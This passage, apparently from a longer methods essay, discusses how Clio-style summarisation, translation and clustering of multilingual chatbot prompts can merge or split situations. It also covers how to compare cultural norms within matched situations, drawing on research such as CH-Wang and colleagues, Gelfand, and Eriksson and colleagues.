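1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads a conversation and answers a question about it, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Its instructions are to answer in English, in at most two sentences, without names, locations or any other proper nouns.
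2. An encoder built for English, all-mpnet-base-v2, turns the answer into 768 numbers.
3. K-means groups the embeddings. The researchers keep k secret, because it would help people work out how much coordinated abuse could escape notice.
4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of up to ten words.
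5. The larger model then groups the clusters under broader headings.

The summary step protects users' privacy and also removes much of the variation in how people write. One WildChat user asked "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". Haiku summarised this in standard English as a request for guidance on reducing a graphics processor's workload. In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a simplified version of Clio with the same encoder. One reason they gave for summarising first is that it brings conversations with similar content but different structure closer together. The same reasoning applies to conversations in different languages.

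The question used to summarise each prompt largely determines what the clusters can represent. For one analysis, Tamkin and colleagues asked what task the model had to perform. That suits a study of how people use chatbots, but it could group a prompt about refusing an elderly uncle a loan with one about declining a colleague's party invitation, because both involve writing a polite refusal. Someone setting norms would need to ask about the people involved and what they owe each other.

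The ban on proper nouns can also remove part of the situation. If a Korean user's uncle asked for money at Chuseok, the autumn holiday when families gather, the summary shouldn't name the holiday. It might say "at a family gathering" or omit the setting.

Summaries can pick up material from the chatbot's replies too, because Haiku reads the whole conversation. Another WildChat user asked for concepts that are real "epistemologically" but not "metaphysically". The published summary lists time, money, rights and several others, which presumably came from the reply, since the user's message names none of them. This is a problem if the chatbot adds different cultural assumptions in different languages. An analyst can reduce this problem by giving the summariser only the user's messages, although later messages may make little sense without the replies.

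Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, again for privacy. This could make a false split worse. If the minimum is 50 and 40 Georgian prompts about family loans form their own cluster, they disappear from the results, though they would have counted in a mixed-language cluster.

### What Clio's 94% accuracy shows

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning and investment, and had a version of Claude divide these into narrower topics and write prompts for each. They varied the language, length and tone of the prompts at random. Claude then continued each conversation as if answering a real user.

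Clio summarised the conversations and formed small clusters without seeing the categories. The researchers then gave Clio the 20 categories and had it assign each small cluster to the one that fitted best. This put 94% of conversations back in their original category, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. The table shows some of the results by language.

| Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English | 95.4% |
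| Spanish | 95.0% |
| Japanese | 94.4% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 94.2% |
| Hindi | 94.1% |
| Arabic | 93.9% |
| Turkish | 93.5% |
| Georgian | 92.7% |

Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since there were only about 1,300 conversations per language. But the test does rule out a gross failure like the one with the Polish survey answers, which all landed in one cluster. If all the Georgian conversations had landed in one cluster, Clio would have assigned them to a single category and got about 5% of them right. Haiku evidently identified the general subject of most conversations in all 15 languages.

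However, the test can't show whether conversations in different languages shared clusters. Suppose Clio had split the 19,476 conversations into 300 clusters, one for each combination of category and language, averaging about 65 conversations each. It would then have assigned all 15 financial planning clusters to the right category, and likewise for the other categories, for a score of 100%. Clusters that mixed the languages perfectly would also have scored 100%. Yet the conditional mutual information between cluster and language would be about 3.9 bits in the first case, the highest possible with 15 languages, and zero in the second.

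The missing test would measure how often conversations on the same topic in different languages ended up in the same small cluster. The researchers' data would allow this, because Claude generated the conversations from known narrower topics.

The researchers also chose languages at random, so language and topic were independent, unlike in real chat logs. The synthetic prompts were probably easier than real ones too, because Claude wrote them all and its Georgian prompts may resemble its English ones more than a Georgian user's would. Korean was not among the 15 languages, and the results by language cover only ordinary topics. On a second set of conversations, about harmful or unethical topics, Clio's overall accuracy was 84%, which the researchers attribute partly to Claude's evasiveness about them.

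The categories are also much broader than situations. Refusing a loan and asking a friend to repay one could both belong to a category about personal money, so mixing them in one cluster would not lower the score.

Tamkin and colleagues also had people check each step. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and the most common fault was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations. They judged only whether a summary reflected the exchange, so "Declining a relative's request for a loan" would pass as a summary of the Korean prompt even though it omits the relative's seniority. Reviewers of the clusters found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. This is useful evidence about false merges at the level of topics, but reviewers who read clusters one at a time can't detect false splits.

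### The topics that stood out in Spanish, Chinese and Japanese

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 2,281,911 real conversations from October and November 2024 to find clusters in which a language was unusually common. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic outlines most popular Claude use cases*, the Spanish clusters concerned economics, child health and environmental conservation. The Chinese ones included elder care and writing crime, thriller and mystery fiction, and the Japanese ones covered anime, manga and economics. On his blog, Willison (2024) gives the ratio for Chinese crime fiction as 4.4.

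Tamkin and colleagues add a warning that several clusters may describe the same behaviour, so other clusters similar to these could have different mixes of languages. This matters a great deal for how to read the ratios. Suppose Chinese makes up 5% of all conversations and 100 of 2,000 conversations about writing crime fiction, which is also 5%. If Clio splits the 2,000 between two clusters, they could look like this:

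| Cluster | Conversations | In Chinese | Chinese share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime fiction, first cluster | 400 | 88 | 22% | 4.4 |
| Crime fiction, second cluster | 1,600 | 12 | 0.75% | 0.15 |
| Both together | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 1 |

An analyst who saw only the first cluster would conclude that Chinese speakers are especially keen on crime fiction, when in this example they are no keener than anyone else. The actual figure may reflect a real interest, but one can't tell without finding the similar clusters and adding them together. Clio's broader headings would make this easier, since two crime-fiction clusters should fall under the same heading.

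The ratios also can't be broken down by country, because Clio doesn't support analysis by geography. Child health could be a common topic among Spanish speakers generally or mainly among those in one region.

### What the English leaves out

How much a translation or summary loses depends on the source language and on what the analyst needs to know. The Korean prompt contains several markers of respect, which differ in whether they should affect the answer:

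| In the Korean | What it conveys | Usual English |
|---|---|---|
| 어른 ("elder") | The relative is senior to the user | "older relative" |
| -시- in 하시는데 | The user's respect for the relative | No equivalent |
| -요 at the end | Politeness towards the chatbot | No equivalent |

The final -요 should not affect how to refuse the loan, so losing it is an advantage. Losing the -시- carries the same risk as erasing honorifics, but a language model can at least follow an instruction to keep -시- and drop -요.

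"Older relative" also loses part of the meaning of 친척 어른, which suggests someone of an older generation. The English phrase could describe a cousin two years older.

Translating kinship terms can lose more. Korean has separate words for a father's older brother (큰아버지) and a mother's brother (외삼촌), but a translator will usually write "uncle" for both. In a family where the father's older brother has particular authority, a user may find it much harder to refuse him. The word 형 is riskier to translate because a man uses it for both his older brother and an older male friend. If a user asks how to refuse a friend he calls 형 who wants a loan, the translation "my brother wants to borrow money" wrongly makes the prompt about family.

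Indirect requests pose a different problem, because even an accurate translation can hide them. Suppose a user writes "큰아버지가 요즘 좀 힘들다고 하시는데 뭐라고 해야 할까요?" ("My father's older brother says things are a little hard lately. What should I say?"). The uncle may be hinting that he needs a loan, or he may just want sympathy. A summary such as "the user wants to comfort an uncle" assumes he wants sympathy and puts the prompt in a cluster about emotional support. A better summary would record both readings.

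Some terms have no short English equivalent. For example, a Korean-speaking user who feels 눈치 about refusing is sensing what others think and expect but haven't said. Translating this as "feels awkward" omits other people's expectations, which may be why the user is asking.

English can also force a translator to add information. The Korean prompt doesn't indicate the relative's sex, but a later sentence in the English version will probably need "he" or "she". The translator's guess can then affect the k-means clustering as easily as something the user wrote.

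### How much meaning translation loses in tests

Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, measured losses of this kind in 5,624 scenes from film and television subtitles. Ten systems translated between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each scene, a language model wrote an average of 16 yes-or-no criteria covering literal meaning, tone and purpose, and social fit, which included honorifics and the speakers' relationship. All ten did best on literal meaning, less well on tone and purpose, and worst on social fit.

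One example is an Indonesian line telling someone that nobody can change the past. Google Translate's Korean version scored in the top quarter on CometKiwi, a standard automatic measure of translation quality, but met only 2 of the 23 criteria because it lost the speaker's warmth.

Automatic scores were a poor guide to which translations needed checking. Among the strongest system's translations, 10.3% to 12.2% of those that an automatic measure scored in the top quarter met no more than 60% of the criteria, while 62.0% to 69.6% of those in the bottom quarter met at least 90%.

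The researchers also gave seven of the systems different amounts of help with about 1,090 difficult scenes. The table shows the percentage of criteria that the translations met.

| Instructions | All | Into Arabic | Into Bengali | Into Indonesian | Into Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate, no context | 36.4 | 24.4 | 46.9 | 43.4 | 32.1 |
| Translate, with the scene's context | 40.3 | 28.6 | 51.3 | 46.8 | 35.8 |
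| With context and a structured analysis of purpose | 49.0 | 32.2 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| The same, with notes on both cultures | 51.3 | 33.9 | 59.8 | 60.2 | 52.4 |

The structured analysis helped much more than the cultural notes did. This suggests that pipelines that make a model work out the speakers' relationship and purpose explicitly, as a fixed record does, are better than ones that only tell it to translate. Even with all the help, the translations met only about half the criteria on these scenes.

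None of the translations was into English, and the criteria partly rewarded natural, socially fitting speech, which an analyst doesn't need. A flat English sentence is enough for clustering if it shows that the relative is senior. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also wrote the checklists and acted as the main judge, although the researchers checked its judgments against those of people and other models. The study gives good reason to expect translation to lose information about relationship and tone, but it doesn't measure how many prompts would change cluster.

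Evidence that models favour English-speaking norms is more indirect. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of taarof, a Persian custom of polite offers and refusals that people don't mean literally. In situations that called for taarof, leading models fell more than 40% short of native speakers and tended towards Western directness. For example, an Iranian shopkeeper may say that the goods cost nothing while expecting the customer to insist on paying. If a user asks how to reply and the model takes the shopkeeper literally, it may classify the prompt as being about thanking someone for a gift.

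The taarof study tested how models behave, so it doesn't show that they misclassify prompts. But a model that doesn't follow the custom is unlikely to summarise a conversation about it correctly. This could matter for the Australian ChatGPT conversations described earlier, where Persian was the second most common language. Accuracy also fell on English translations in the earlier cultural-task test, which suggests that translating prompts can cause similar errors.

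### Quality and cost by language

Average translation quality can hide poor results for particular languages. Haznitrama and Oh found that Bengali was easy to translate into but the hardest of their four languages to translate from, and that Arabic was the reverse. They suggest that the systems had trouble understanding Bengali and trouble adapting text to Arabic. The difficulty with Bengali matters more to an analyst translating everything into English, because a system that misunderstands a prompt can't describe the situation in it.

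The choice of system can matter more than the language. In six-turn conversations, small commercial language models met 92% to 94% of the criteria, while NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, and Tiny Aya, a small language model, met 45% to 47%. NLLB-200 scored lower partly because it received only the text, without the context or instructions that the language models had. An analyst might still prefer one of the weaker two because they can run locally, which keeps users' messages private.

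Cost depends mainly on how many tokens the model reads and writes. Tamkin and colleagues estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens, of which the summaries accounted for $45.00. They didn't divide this by language, but their prices allow a rough comparison. At $0.25 per million tokens read and $1.25 per million written, with 300 tokens of instructions each time, 100,000 texts would cost:

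| Text | Summary of 100 tokens | Full English translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, about 1,000 in English | $45.00 | $157.50 |
| 3,000 tokens, about 1,000 in English | $95.00 | $207.50 |
| 50 tokens, about 50 in English | $21.25 | $15.00 |

The second row is for a language whose script takes three times as many tokens as English. Summarising a conversation in that language costs about twice as much as summarising one in English, even though the summary isn't any longer. A threefold token ratio is plausible, because one model in the earlier Bangla test needed about three times as many tokens per character in native script as in Latin letters. Prices have changed since 2024, so the ratios are more useful than the amounts. Translating a single short prompt in full costs so little that price is no reason to prefer a summary.

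### Clustering on a fixed record

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, shows that a fixed list can work at a large scale, although it used the list to describe Claude's replies rather than to sort prompts. The researchers began with 3,307 values, such as warmth or accuracy, that *Values in the Wild* (2025) had identified in earlier conversations. They merged values with similar meanings by hand, which left 339, and then had Claude mark each as present or absent in 309,815 conversations.

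The researchers drew equally on the 20 most common languages, which stopped English from dominating the patterns they found. Claude also labelled each conversation's task and topic, and the values the user expressed, so that the researchers could allow for these when comparing languages. An analyst clustering prompts could take both precautions.

With a fixed list, the same thing gets the same label whatever words the user chose, but someone has to decide which labels to include. People merging thousands of labels into a few hundred must judge, for example, whether a duty to one's parents and loyalty to one's family are the same thing, and their answer may depend on the language they are thinking in. Reviewers of the earlier study confirmed that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This suggests there were few outright mistakes, but an accurate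 label can still be too broad.

Liu and colleagues had a language model pick up to five keywords per conversation from a list of about 200 and used them to describe finished clusters. To protect privacy, some versions of the list included only keywords that came up often enough, which might also exclude concepts that matter mainly to a small language community.

Labels may also depend on the language of the text. Anthropic found that Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, partly through polite language. Its replies in those languages may really be warmer, but Claude might also be labelling routine Hindi courtesies as warmth. Controlling for task and topic wouldn't remove such an error. Having Claude label translations of the same replies could test for it.

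Blank fields in prompt records also cause problems. Most Korean prompts about relatives show through grammar whether the user speaks of them respectfully, while most English prompts don't. If the analyst treats "not stated" as an ordinary value, the respect field becomes a fairly good indicator that a prompt was in Korean, which brings back the language signal. If the model instead fills the English blanks with a guess of "none", it creates a cultural difference that no user reported.

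A safer rule is to compare two records only on the fields filled in for both, and to require a minimum number of these so that two nearly empty records don't count as identical. This rule works with k-medoids, which uses the distances between records and takes an actual record as the centre of each cluster, but not with ordinary k-means, which needs a number in every position.

The analyst also has to choose how much weight to give each field. If the request and the relationship affect the answer most, a difference in either can count for more than a difference in setting. An ordinary text embedding also has such weights, but nobody chose them and they are hard to inspect.

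### Keeping what translation would drop

The first precaution is to store each original prompt with its translation or summary, and to show both to anyone who reads the cluster. A Korean-speaking reader can then see the honorific marker -시-, which is missing from the English.

Clustering on the original text as well as the translation is riskier. In the earlier toy case, with languages at ±2 and situations at ±1, suppose the analyst adds squared distances between the original embeddings, weighted by a, to squared distances between the translation embeddings, weighted by 1 − a. If translation completely removes the language gap, the variance between languages is 4a and the variance between situations is 1. K-means with two clusters then splits by situation only if a is below 0.25. With more clusters, even a smaller weight could bring back the false splits.

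Another precaution is to add a separate field where the model records anything lost in the translation or summary. For the Korean prompt, it might write that the user refers to the relative with an honorific verb. This note should stay out of the encoder's input, since notes about honorific verbs would come almost entirely from languages that have them. After clustering, norm-setters can use such notes to check whether those prompts need a different answer from the rest. If a note implies a fact that also applies in other languages, such as the relative's seniority, the model should enter that fact in the ordinary field.

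An analyst could also run the pipeline through a second language and compare the clusters. Korean and Hindi mark respect that English leaves out, so two prompts that share a cluster in English but not in Korean may be a false merge. As with translation pairs, though, the translator may have to invent a level of respect. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) studied honorifics for people and other figures. In its Hindi translation task, GPT-4o used honorifics in 56.1% of cases, compared with 86.6% in Hindi Wikipedia. When the text didn't name the person, the models' choices varied erratically. Users asking about a relative rarely give a name, so a second language is better for finding prompts to review than for deciding which cluster they belong in.

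Pairs that differ in one important fact, suggested earlier for finding false merges, test more directly what the pipeline keeps. If the analyst replaces 친척 어른 with 친척 동생, a younger relative, and the summary stays the same, the summariser is dropping seniority. Changing a friend to a brother works the same way. Bilingual speakers need to write the pairs only once, and the analyst can rerun them whenever the model or its instructions change. Running a language detector on the output is also worthwhile, because an English encoder will handle a summary badly if it is in Korean.

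Native speakers must still read a sample from each language, because prepared tests cover only the losses someone anticipated. They should first read the original and write down the facts that would change how they would answer the prompt, then look for those facts in the English. Reading the English first makes it easy to accept a fluent summary that leaves something out. The sample should include translations with both high and low automatic scores. If 100 summaries in a language contain no serious error, the true error rate could still be about 3%, which in a large collection would mean thousands of prompts filed under the wrong situation.

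## Comparing norms across cultures within matched situations

Once prompts about the same situation share a cluster, norm-setters can check whether people from different cultures judge it the same way. This comparison needs matched situations, which are cases from two languages or cultures that readers consider the same. Without them, norm-setters can find a disagreement that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

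### How bad clusters distort the comparison

Suppose norm-setters ask people in cultures A and B whether a blunt refusal would be fitting, using prompts from each group's own culture. In both cultures, people approve in 80% of work cases and 20% of family cases. One cluster mixes the two kinds of case. Work accounts for 75% of the prompts from A but only 25% of those from B, so the overall approval rates are:

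A: 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65%

B: 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35%

An analyst who saw only the totals would conclude that people in A are much blunter, although the two cultures agree completely.

The mix of cases can even reverse a real difference. If people in A approved in only 70% of work cases and 10% of family cases, they would be 10 points less approving than people in B in both situations. Their overall approval rate would still be 55%, 20 points higher than B's. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

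An analyst who knows which prompts concern work can separate the two effects. Let p(s) be the share of a culture's prompts that concern situation s, and a(s) its approval rate there. A bar marks the average of the two cultures' values. The difference between the totals is then

Σ [p_A(s) − p_B(s)] ā(s) + Σ p̄(s) [a_A(s) − a_B(s)]

The first sum comes from what people ask about, and the second comes from their norms. In the reversed example, the first sum is +30 points and the second is −10. In the original example, the second sum is zero.

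Pooling judgments can also hide a real difference between cultures. Suppose a cluster contains a single situation, refusing a loan to an older relative, and 70% of people in culture A but only 30% in culture B approve of a blunt refusal. If the norm-setters pool equal numbers of judgments from each culture, approval is 50%. They might mistake this for indecision and leave the choice open, even though each culture has a clear majority. If 90% of the judgments come from A, pooled approval is 66%, which looks like a moderate majority and hides B's opposing view. The clustering is correct in both cases, and the pooling error can be fixed by storing the judge's culture with each judgment.

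Clusters that contain only one language allow no comparison between languages, and clusters with very few prompts in one language allow only a very imprecise one. Suppose a Korean-only cluster has 30% approval and an English-only cluster has 70%. The gap could come from culture, or from Korean users asking about elders while English users ask about colleagues. Neither further analysis of these judgments nor more judgments of the same kind could separate the two explanations. In a mixed cluster with only four English judgments, split two against two, the true English approval rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

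Researchers have tried two ways of matching situations across cultures. They can take separate collections in two languages and search one for counterparts to the situations in the other, or they can write the situations first and show them to people in every culture.

### Matching American situations to Chinese questions

In *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment*, CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues (2023) matched situations from two separate collections. The American collection was Social Chemistry 101, a set of everyday situations taken from Reddit and other sources. Crowdworkers had written rules of thumb for these situations, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5 AM", and 94% of the crowdworkers had spent at least ten years in the United States. The Chinese collection was Zhihu, a question-and-answer site with over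 101 million monthly users. The researchers matched situations because small changes in context can alter behaviour. They cite an experiment in which Japanese participants' preference for conformity disappeared when nobody was observing them.

They proceeded as follows:

1. They translated every American situation into Chinese, searched Zhihu for it and saved the top 100 questions. This gave them 508,681 different questions with answers.
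2. Zhihu's search favoured questions that named the same people or things, whatever the question was about. The researchers therefore compared situations and questions again, using embeddings from the multilingual model XLM-R. They matched them one to one and set a cosine similarity threshold of 0.895, which left 3,069 matches.
3. GPT-3, a language model, read the most upvoted answer to each matched question and wrote the norms it found there as rules of thumb in English.
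4. For each American norm, GPT-3 chose the most relevant Chinese norm, if there was one. It labelled the pair as agreeing, conflicting or unrelated and explained its choice.
5. Three reviewers, each with at least ten years' experience of both cultures, checked the matches, norms, labels and explanations and corrected them.

About 80% of the matches in a random sample of 100 were correct, which puts the true share between roughly 71% and 87%. XLM-R's poor results in the earlier search tests would suggest a lower share, but this task was easier because Zhihu's search had already narrowed the candidates. The candidates were also all in Chinese, so weak alignment was enough.

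The 0.895 threshold can't be reused with another encoder, because similarity scores for unrelated texts vary between encoders. An analyst would have to choose a new threshold by having bilingual readers check matches at several similarity levels.

The reviewers in the last step found invented norms in about 5% of cases, overturned 38.1% of GPT-3's labels, and rewrote a further 3.0% of the explanations. Without this review, wrong labels would have far outnumbered the conflicts in the final data. The researchers also tested GPT-4, a newer model, which scored 62.9 out of 100 at assigning the labels. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so these error rates are probably out of date. An analyst can measure the current rate by having bilingual reviewers label a sample before they see the model's labels.

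The final pairs divided as follows:

| Relation between the norms | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of related pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 1,059 | 35% | 71% |
| Conflict | 432 | 14% | 29% |
| No relation | 1,578 | 51% | – |

A table in the paper's appendix swaps the counts for agreement and no relation, but the main text consistently gives the figures shown here.

The 51% includes mismatched situations, which the researchers kept as examples of unrelated norms for training models, so it doesn't measure how far the two cultures differ. If 20% of the matches were wrong, they account for about 610 of the 1,578 unrelated pairs. The other 960 or so would be correct matches in which the Chinese answer didn't address the American norm. For instance, the American norm might be to attend a friend's wedding, while the top Chinese answer discusses only the gift. Matching situations therefore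 doesn't guarantee that people have judged the same action.

The 29% conflict rate among related pairs is the more useful figure for comparing norms. However, the pairs are not all independent, because the 3,069 pairs use only 1,173 American norms, each appearing 2.6 times on average.

### What counted as a conflict

The researchers told GPT-3 to label norms as conflicting when they express opposite attitudes, but they applied the label more loosely in their own example. It paired the American norm "You should attend your friend's wedding" with a Chinese norm that a friend will understand if you can't come. They labelled this a conflict because the American norm expresses disapproval of staying away and the Chinese norm is more neutral, though many people would accept both.

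In another pair, it is acceptable to ask for money back under the American norm, but impolite to ask directly under the Chinese norm. A chatbot that suggested an indirect request might satisfy both. One answer might therefore suit both users in some of the 432 conflicts, and norm-setters would need to ask reviewers directly whether it could.

Using only the most upvoted answer also reduces a divided opinion to a single view. In one of the study's situations, a student tells a teacher that a classmate cheated. The American norm is that telling tales is wrong, while the Chinese norm is that reporting the cheating is not wrong. Suppose that 45% of Americans and 55% of Chinese people approve of reporting it. Comparing the leading view in each country would show disagreement, even though the gap is only 10 points. If the figures were 55% and 90%, the same method would show agreement despite a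 35-point gap. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their differences may reflect competing norms within one culture. Counting upvotes for several answers to each question would roughly measure how divided opinion is within each culture, though upvotes come only from people who chose to read and vote.

They also tested whether conflicts were more common in some of the ten topics that software had found in the situations. Three topics, all to do with separation or family trouble, had statistically significant correlations with conflict. The researchers connect this to a stronger Chinese distinction between outsiders and one's own family and friends. That is plausible, but the correlations were only 0.06 and 0.07, and even the larger one accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation. The p-values were 0.01 and 0.02, which wouldn't pass a strict correction for testing ten topics.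 This evidence is too weak to decide which situations need separate norms.

### What the search left out

A high threshold favours situations that people in both countries describe in similar words. An American might ask whether it is wrong to refuse an uncle a loan, while a Chinese user with the same problem asks how to stay on good terms with an uncle who needs help buying a flat. The similarity between these two prompts could easily fall below the 0.895 threshold. The excluded cases may be those where the cultures see the problem differently, so the rate of conflict among the matched situations may not hold for them.

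Checking 100 accepted matches shows how many were right, but not how many good matches the method missed. To estimate how many it missed, bilingual readers could take a random sample of American situations, look for Chinese counterparts by hand and count how many of these the software had also found.

Because the search began with American situations, it couldn't find Chinese problems without an American counterpart. One example is how much cash to give at the wedding of a colleague who gave less at the asker's own wedding. If no American had posted anything similar, the search would miss this question, however common it was on Zhihu. The remedy is to search in both directions and report the share of situations without a match in each. People setting norms need those unmatched situations too, since users will ask about them.

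The two sites also represent only part of each country. Over 80% of Zhihu's users have at least a bachelor's degree, and the researchers note that the site moderates content as Chinese law requires. People anywhere may ask few questions about situations that everyone knows how to handle, so difficult or disputed cases are probably more common in both collections than in daily life.

### Surveys that fix the situations in advance

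A survey can avoid the matching step by giving everyone the same situations. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, 2011) reports a survey of 6,823 people in 33 nations, who rated how appropriate 12 behaviours, such as arguing, crying and flirting, would be in 15 settings, such as a bank, a funeral and a bus. For each language version, one translator worked from the English, a second translated the result back, and the two discussed and resolved any discrepancies.

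Participants also rated six statements about how strong and well enforced social norms were in their country. Their ratings gave each nation a tightness score, from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan. In tighter nations, people rated fewer behaviours as appropriate across the settings (a correlation of 0.55).

Differences between nations accounted for 13% of the variation in individuals' answers about tightness and 31% of the variation in their ratings of how restrictive the settings were. Most of the variation was therefore among people in the same nation, although some of that must be random error. A user's country gives only limited information about their norms.

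People in some countries choose extreme or agreeable answers more often, whatever the question. Gelfand corrected for this by subtracting each person's average response from their answers. Like centring embeddings by language, this risks removing a real difference, in this case a tendency to approve of more things. In this survey, the results were much the same without the correction.

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) repeated much of the survey on a larger scale. It kept ten of the settings and all 12 behaviours, and added resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reuses the data and gives the number of questionnaire translations.

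| | Gelfand | Eriksson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | 2000–2003 | 2023–2024 |
| Participants | 6,823 | 25,422 |
| Nations or societies | 33 | 90 |
| Combinations of behaviour and setting | 180 | 150 |
| Language versions | 21 | 41 |
| Ratings per participant | All combinations | A random subset |

In the newer survey, norms varied far more between situations than between societies. People everywhere ranked the 150 combinations similarly by appropriateness, and they largely agreed on why someone might object. The researchers divided societies into two groups by moral values and compared how often people in each group called a behaviour vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. The correlations between the groups were 0.96, 0.92 and 0.88, respectively.

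Societies differed more in how much weight they gave these objections. The researchers measured what they call individualistic morality with dilemmas, such as whether to cause someone pain or be disloyal to one's kin. Societies with high scores were more permissive overall but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. On a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, average appropriateness was 0.28 higher for each additional point of individualistic morality. Morality scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, so the model predicts a gap of about 0.9 in average appropriateness between the two.

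This result strengthens the case for careful clustering, because if situations affect judgments more than societies do, mixing two situations can easily create an apparent cultural difference larger than the real ones. It is also a reason to record why people object, since two groups may recognise the same problem and disagree only about how serious it is.

### How far the survey results extend to chatbot prompts

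The surveys asked about mundane behaviour, mostly in public, and not about loans or duties to parents. Eriksson and colleagues note that they didn't study hierarchical relationships, where authority and loyalty would be relevant. The way the Ghanaian and American participants described earlier divided money among parents, spouse and child suggests that cultures could differ more in such relationships. Norms about refusing an elder may therefore be less similar worldwide than norms about singing in a library.

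The surveys also describe situations in less detail than chatbot prompts usually do. "Crying on a bus" leaves out who is crying and why, so people in one country may picture a child and those in another an adult. Similarly, "a party" could mean a dance with strangers or a dinner with relatives. Participants may therefore judge different cases even when the wording is identical. The researchers could check this by asking some participants what they imagined.

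A fixed list can miss local situations, just as a search that starts from American posts can. Gelfand adapted the behaviours and settings from an earlier measure, and the newer survey took most of its list from hers. Eriksson and colleagues asked local collaborators to report anything irrelevant to their society. This can identify items that fit badly but can't supply missing ones. To meet local ethics requirements, they also left out kissing in Saudi Arabia, and kissing and flirting in Kuwait. If norms about these behaviours are especially strict there, the missing answers make the societies look more alike than they are.

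Neither survey drew representative samples. In the newer one, 55% of participants were students, 23.5% were not, and the status of the rest is unknown. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed an attention check, and the pass rate varied widely between societies. The main results held when the researchers excluded those who failed. Average answers about personal freedom and religious belief also correlated at 0.72 and 0.81 with those from representative surveys. These checks support using the data to see which societies differ more than they support using it to estimate exact levels of approval.

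Precision also depends on the number of judgments per situation. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* reports a median of 54 ratings for each combination in each society. If norm-setters instead asked a yes-or-no question and got 54 answers from each of two cultures, the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 percentage points. With 400 answers from each, it would be about 7. Comparing hundreds of situations at that precision would take many judges, so norm-setters would probably have to start with the most common or most serious situations.

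Simulating participants with a language model would be cheaper, but the main objection, which the title of that paper states, is that simulated panels can understate cultural variation. This would hide the differences that norm-setters are looking for.

Judgments should also come from the same period. Across 22 societies, crying became more acceptable by an average of 0.56 points in about twenty years, and flirting became less acceptable by 0.34. The change for crying is more than half the predicted gap between Ethiopia and Sweden. Comparing Japanese ratings from 2003 with Mexican ones from 2023 would therefore confuse cultural differences with changes over time.

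### Why language is a poor label for culture

An analyst comparing cultures needs to know which culture each judgment comes from. Language is the usual proxy for culture because every prompt is written in some language, whereas few users mention their country or beliefs. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* describes language as the default carrier of cultural information "by necessity rather than by design". *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) lists other common proxies, including country and answers to values surveys, and recommends treating each as a partial view of a culture.

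Gelfand's tightness scores show how much speakers of the same language can differ. The table groups the samples by the language of the survey.

| Survey language | Tightness scores |
|---|---|
| English | Singapore 10.4, United Kingdom 6.9, France 6.3, United States 5.1, Australia 4.4, New Zealand 3.9 |
| Spanish | Mexico 7.2, Spain 5.4, Venezuela 3.7 |
| Portuguese | Portugal 7.8, Brazil 3.5 |
| Chinese | Mainland China 7.9, Hong Kong 6.3 |
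| German | Former East Germany 7.5, Austria 6.8, former West Germany 6.5 |
| Dutch | Belgium 5.6, Netherlands 3.3 |

The scores for English cover more than half the range across all the samples. The French participants attended or were affiliated with English-speaking institutions, so they also show that people may answer in English without coming from an English-speaking country.

Differences in who took part may explain some of the gaps. Only 1.3% of the Venezuelan sample were students, compared with about 40% of the Mexican and Spanish samples, and the Venezuelans were older on average. Tightness is also a general measure, so it doesn't capture what people think of any one situation. Even so, an average for "Spanish speakers" would depend heavily on how many came from each country. A sample with equal numbers of Mexicans and Venezuelans would average 5.45, almost the same as Spain's score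 and far from both Mexico's and Venezuela's.

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing language models' values with those of people in one country, all speakers of a language, and people worldwide. It includes Danish and Dutch because most speakers of each live in one country. Language is therefore a better guide to culture in these cases, but the gap between the Belgian and Dutch samples is still a reason for caution.

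Language is also an unreliable label for culture when users are multilingual. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of Luxembourg, whose official languages are Luxembourgish, French and German. French is the language of law, but in other settings people choose a language partly based on whom they are addressing. Someone there might ask a chatbot about a lease in French and about her mother in Luxembourgish. An analyst who labeled culture by language would count her as two people from different cultures, and would mistake a difference between legal and family questions for a difference between French and Luxembourgish speakers.

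English is the hardest case because, as the same paper notes, it is both the language of particular cultures and a shared language for people from other cultures. A user in Seoul may write in English because she works in it or expects better answers. A migrant may write in English about a conflict with parents who live in another country, and a grandchild of migrants may write in the family language but share the norms of classmates.

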